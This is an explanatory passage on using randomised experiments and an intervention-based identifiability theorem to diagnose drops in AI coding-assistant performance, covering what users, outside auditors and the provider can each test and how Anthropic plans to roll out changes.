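An experiment can separate the effect of the new model from that of adaptive thinking. Suppose reads per edit is 6 with the old model, 3 with the new model when adaptive thinking is on, and 4.5 with the new model when it is off. Adaptive thinking then accounts for 1.5 of the fall and the new model for the other 1.5. The user could switch adaptive thinking off, so they could have run this test at the time.

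### Identification through interventions

Tolle and colleagues proved a general result about what such experiments can achieve. Their model is a state-space model with curved responses:

x_(t+1) = m_t ⊙ g(x_t) + B u_t + ε_t

y_t = f(x_t) + noise

The vector x_t contains the hidden variables and y_t the observed series. The function g describes how the hidden variables evolve, f describes how they produce the observations, u_t contains the interventions, and B describes which hidden variables each intervention affects. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask m_t is 0 for any variable that an intervention acts on and 1 for the rest, so a variable under intervention no longer depends on its own past. Tolle and colleagues call this a hard intervention.

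If the assumptions below hold, unlimited data determine the hidden variables except for their order, scale and starting point. The analyst has to know when each intervention happened but not which hidden variable it affected, because the data reveal that too. The main assumptions are:

- Different hidden states always produce different average observations, and f and g are smooth.
- The random shocks ε_t are Gaussian, with variances and correlations that never change.
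- Measurement noise does not destroy the information in the averages. Ordinary Gaussian and Poisson noise both qualify.
- The interventions do not depend on the hidden state or the shocks.
- Under every intervention, and with none, the hidden variables can take any values.
- For every pair of hidden variables, some intervention acts on one of the two but not the other.

The proof first removes the measurement noise, then shows that any two models that fit the data equally well must have hidden variables that are linear mixtures of each other, apart from a constant. Interventions rule out these mixtures. For example, if the true hidden drivers are f₁ and f₂, a rival model might use f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. When an experimenter sets f₁ to random values regardless of its value the day before, f₁ no longer depends on the past in the true model. Both mixtures in the rival model still depend on yesterday's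 f₂, so the rival can't represent the experiment as a hard intervention on any of its variables.

The last assumption can be met with few interventions, because each hidden variable only needs its own pattern of being affected or left alone. Two interventions can be enough for four variables. One could act on variables A and B, and the other on A and C, while neither acts on D. Three could be enough for eight. But if no intervention affects either of two variables, the theorem does not guarantee that they can be separated. For a user who can change effort and prompts but not routing or numerical precision, those two variables are routing and precision.

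The theorem assumes unlimited data. In Tolle and colleagues' simulations of a system with two stable states, recovery of the hidden variables rose from near chance with no interventions to near perfect with about 600. Varying the interventions' strength helped more than varying their timing, and identical pulses at regular intervals worked worst. Models reproduced the recordings well even when their hidden variables were wrong, so this was a poor guide to recovery. A better check was how well a model forecast everything that followed when given only the starting state.

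Several of the assumptions fail for AI services. An effort setting moves in steps between a few levels, so it can't take every value and its shocks are not Gaussian. Counts that are usually zero don't distinguish between hidden states. Some interventions are also too soft. Setting effort to maximum overrides the default completely, but asking the model in a prompt to think harder only nudges it. Simulations suggest that the method tolerates some softness. Nobody appears to have used it on AI logs, and for now it is mainly useful for choosing which experiments to run.

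### Who can change what

| | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| User | Effort level, adaptive thinking, context window, own instructions, whether to resume an idle session or start a new one | Routing, servers, the provider's experiments |
| Outside auditor | Access route, cloud platform, type of account, added system prompt, idle time before a request | Routing within a platform, servers, hidden parts of the product |
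| Provider | One prompt line, setting, software version or server at a time, for a random share of traffic | The user's projects and reactions |

Users tried interventions in spring 2026, with conflicting results. One wrote on Hacker News that setting effort to maximum and turning adaptive thinking off restored the earlier performance but used tokens about 40% faster. noxa reported poor results with the same two settings. Neither had a comparison group, and both knew which settings they were using when they judged the output.

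A more convincing test would choose the setting at random for each session and compare reads per edit between the two groups. The number of sessions needed depends on how much reads per edit varies between sessions. If its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, about 60 sessions with each setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one third. A team that runs 50 agents at once could collect these quickly. But it has to run the experiment while the suspected change is still in force, because a user can't restore a server configuration that the provider has replaced.

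An outside auditor can send the same probe by several routes. A fall in performance on Anthropic's API but not on Vertex AI would suggest a serving fault, as in 2025. A fall in Claude Code but on neither API would suggest a fault in the product itself, as in 2026. The auditor can also continue one session immediately and a copy of it after more than an hour. This would have directly tested for the idle-session bug, but the auditor would have had to think of trying it.

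Only the provider can intervene on every part of its system, but it still has to test under the right conditions. Anthropic's early tests missed the idle-session bug partly because a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code changes. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the relevant repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Reading the code this way can identify a cause without any statistics.

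Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, keep removing lines to see what each one does, and introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout is most informative when the provider picks the early users at random and records who they were. Two changes introduced in the same week would then reach different random groups, so the provider could estimate each change's effect separately.
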